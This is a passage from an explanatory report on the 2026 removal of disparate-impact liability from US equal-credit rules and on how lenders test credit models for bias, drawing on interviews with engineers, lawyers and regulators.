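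Lending law is easier to change, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 does not mention disparate impact. The disparate-impact rule came from Regulation B, which implements the act and had included an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, removed the test. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* states that ECOA "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". The CFPB also stopped lenders from using race, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to people who might otherwise not get it. This removed one of the few lawful ways for lenders to consider race openly.

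Two advocacy groups and two companies that help lenders test for bias sued over the revised ECOA rule on May 27 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule, so it took effect on July 21. Written arguments are scheduled through January 12, 2027, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. The outcome is hard to predict. Courts have consistently read ECOA as covering disparate impact, but the act lacks the wording that usually supports such claims, and the present Supreme Court may give weight to that omission.

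Disparate impact still matters for many loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB describes that act and state laws as unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules. But those state laws are not entirely secure, because the executive order also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides such laws, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

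### How lenders test their models

American lenders have worked under these rules for decades, so they probably have the longest practical experience of algorithmic fairness. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) conducted 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, and grouped the responses into themes. They recruited people partly through their own contacts and spoke to nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators, so the results show the range of practices better than how common each one is. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed its rule.

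Everyone they interviewed at an institution covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Rate the model's risk, which is highest if it decides who gets credit or at what price.
2. Check the features for sensitive attributes and obvious proxies.
3. For high-risk models, compare the results between groups.
4. If the gap is large, search for a less discriminatory algorithm, meaning one that performs about as well with a smaller gap.

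A common measure for the third step is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by the other's. For the example lender, it is 32/64, or 0.5. In employment, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Outside mortgage lending, lenders rarely have data on race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. One engineer said that firms mostly test for race and sex, although the law protects other groups too.

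Another lender compares its model's predicted default rates for each group with past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. This is close to a bias-preserving test, because it accepts the gap on the grounds that it already exists.

Firms search for a better model in very different ways. Most participants described removing one feature at a time and retraining, which several considered useless for complex models. A few firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy, was meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept a similar loss to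 reduce a disparity.

Fear of liability for disparate treatment makes it harder to search for less discriminatory models. Many firms keep data on race away from the people who build models, and some also withhold the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias, but limited how often they could use it to keep them from working out people's race through repeated runs. With their lawyers' approval, some firms used group data only to choose among models they had already trained. Black and colleagues reject the common industry view that the law forbids any use of such data in building a model.

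Lenders in these programmes investigate when approval rates are unequal, but they do not treat parity as the goal. A good search might find a model that identifies more of B's reliable borrowers, but better prediction alone would not close the gap, because only half as many people in B would repay. The lender would then write a memo explaining the business reason for the remaining gap. Executives usually decide how much profit to give up for a smaller gap, and one lawyer saw no expectation that a bank make unprofitable decisions.

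Lenders kept these programmes going mainly because they might face an examination, in which regulators visit a lender and inspect its models whether or not anyone has complained. Participants worried much less about private lawsuits. Before it changed Regulation B, the CFPB had said that it would stop bringing bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. Lenders that searched for fairer models mainly to satisfy its examiners now have much less reason to continue, even where the Fair Housing Act or state law still applies.
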